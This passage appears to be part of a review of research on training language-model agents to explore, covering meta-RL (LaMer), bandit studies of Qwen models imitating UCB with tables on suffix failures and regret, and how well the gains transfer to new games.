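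These gains depended on reasoning. A model trained without it performed only about as well as an untrained model that could reason. Rewarding exploration directly also helped. When the model received a 1-point bonus during training for each new button it tried, it tried 70% of the buttons rather than 50%.

A more basic weakness of ordinary rewards, in games that an agent can play repeatedly, is that a failed attempt earns nothing even if it reveals how the game works. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) addresses this with LaMer, a method that trains a model on several attempts at the same game in a row. The model writes a reflection after each attempt and sees it in the next. Rewards from later attempts also count towards earlier ones, so the model can be rewarded for exploring in the first attempt. With a small Qwen3 model, the paper reports gains over ordinary reinforcement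 learning of 11% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, 14% in Minesweeper and 19% in a simulated online shop.

### Better on average, but more likely to give up

Training for reward can also teach an agent to stop exploring too soon. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on bandit games with five options and 50 rounds, then tested it on 64 new games of 300 rounds. The model saw each option's average payoff and number of tries, and reasoned before choosing. They trained one version on the game's payoffs, one on rewards for matching UCB's choices, and one on written examples of UCB's calculations.

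| Player | Average reward per round | Best option chosen | Games with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.79 | 63% | 0% |
| Trained on payoffs | 1.01 | 80% | 4.7% |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 86% | 9.4% |
| Trained on UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 81% | 6.2% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 81% | 4.7% |
| Greedy rule | 1.01 | 72% | 25% |

The model rewarded for matching UCB earned slightly more than UCB itself, but it gave up on the best option in six games, compared with three for UCB and none for the untrained model. If training had no effect, a split of six to none would arise by chance only 1% to 2% of the time. The split of six to three is much weaker evidence of a difference, since one at least that lopsided would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

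The model's written reasoning offers a better explanation than the counts. It had settled on its own version of UCB's bonus. With $n_a$ as the number of tries of option $a$ and $t$ as the round, the two bonuses are

$$\text{UCB: } 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}} \qquad\qquad \text{model: } 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\ln (n_a+1)}{n_a}}$$

UCB's bonus for a neglected option keeps growing because $t$ rises every round, while the model's bonus stays the same until the model tries the option again. Suppose the better of two options had bad luck and averaged 0.1 over two tries, while the other has settled at an average of 0.8. UCB's bonus for the unlucky option is 0.70 in round 50. In round 150 the bonus reaches about 0.79, the option's total overtakes the other's, and UCB tries it again. The model's bonus for that option stays at 0.37, so the model never goes back to it.

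The reward for imitating UCB partly explains why training produced this version. In the first 50 rounds, UCB chose the option with the highest average 83% of the time. A model could therefore earn most of the reward by always choosing that option, even though UCB explored in the other rounds.

An average can hide this problem. Suppose the best option pays 0.2 more per round than the others. A careful agent spends 60 rounds on weaker options in every game, then stays with the best. A hasty agent spends 15 rounds on weaker options in 90 of 100 games, but never chooses the best option in the other 10.

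| Regret | 300 rounds | 3,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, every game | 12 | 12 |
| Hasty agent, 90 games | 3 | 3 |
| Hasty agent, 10 games | 60 | 600 |
| Hasty agent, average | 8.7 | 62.7 |

Over 300 rounds the hasty agent looks better, and a developer who trains on average reward will select it. Over 3,000 rounds its average is five times worse. Even in the short game, the choice depends on who bears the losses. A company with thousands of agents may reasonably prefer the hasty agent for its lower average loss, but a customer who relies on one agent may not want a one-in-ten chance of the worst result.

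These findings differ from those of Schmied and colleagues, whose model explored more after training, but the two models started with different faults. Their small Gemma model left many buttons untried, so exploring more raised its reward. Before training, the Qwen model chose the option with the best average in only 65% of rounds, so it could gain by exploring less. Training on reward corrects whichever fault lowers reward more in the training games, and it can overcorrect. The two studies also measured different things, and an agent can try every option once and still abandon the best one.

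### Which gains carry over to new games

Skills learned in bandit training transfer to other bandits. After training on UCB's play in easy games with five options, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a win rate of 48.4% in hard games with 20 options, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model given a summary of the history. The Qwen models kept their advantage in games six times as long as those in training.

Transfer between types of payoff was less reliable. Chen and colleagues trained one model on written UCB calculations from games that paid only 0 or 1. In games with negative payoffs, it made systematic errors in simple arithmetic and then often ignored its own results. A model whose training included negative payoffs handled both types of game. So did the model rewarded for matching UCB in the 0-or-1 games, perhaps because it had to find its own way of calculating. The models trained directly on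 payoffs also transferred, but their worst games varied more.

The evidence doesn't show that training on bandits helps an agent with other kinds of game. Schmied and colleagues also improved Gemma 2 2B's play at noughts and crosses, but they did so by training it on that game. Its average result against a random opponent rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and 0 a draw. Training over repeated attempts is a more promising route to general skill, because LaMer's agents, which were trained this way, did better than ordinary trained agents on harder and unfamiliar tasks.

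DORA Explorer needed no training and used the same settings in all five sets of text adventures. A developer who does train a model should test it on held-out games that include losses and that are longer and have more options than the training games. These tests should measure both suffix failures and average reward.
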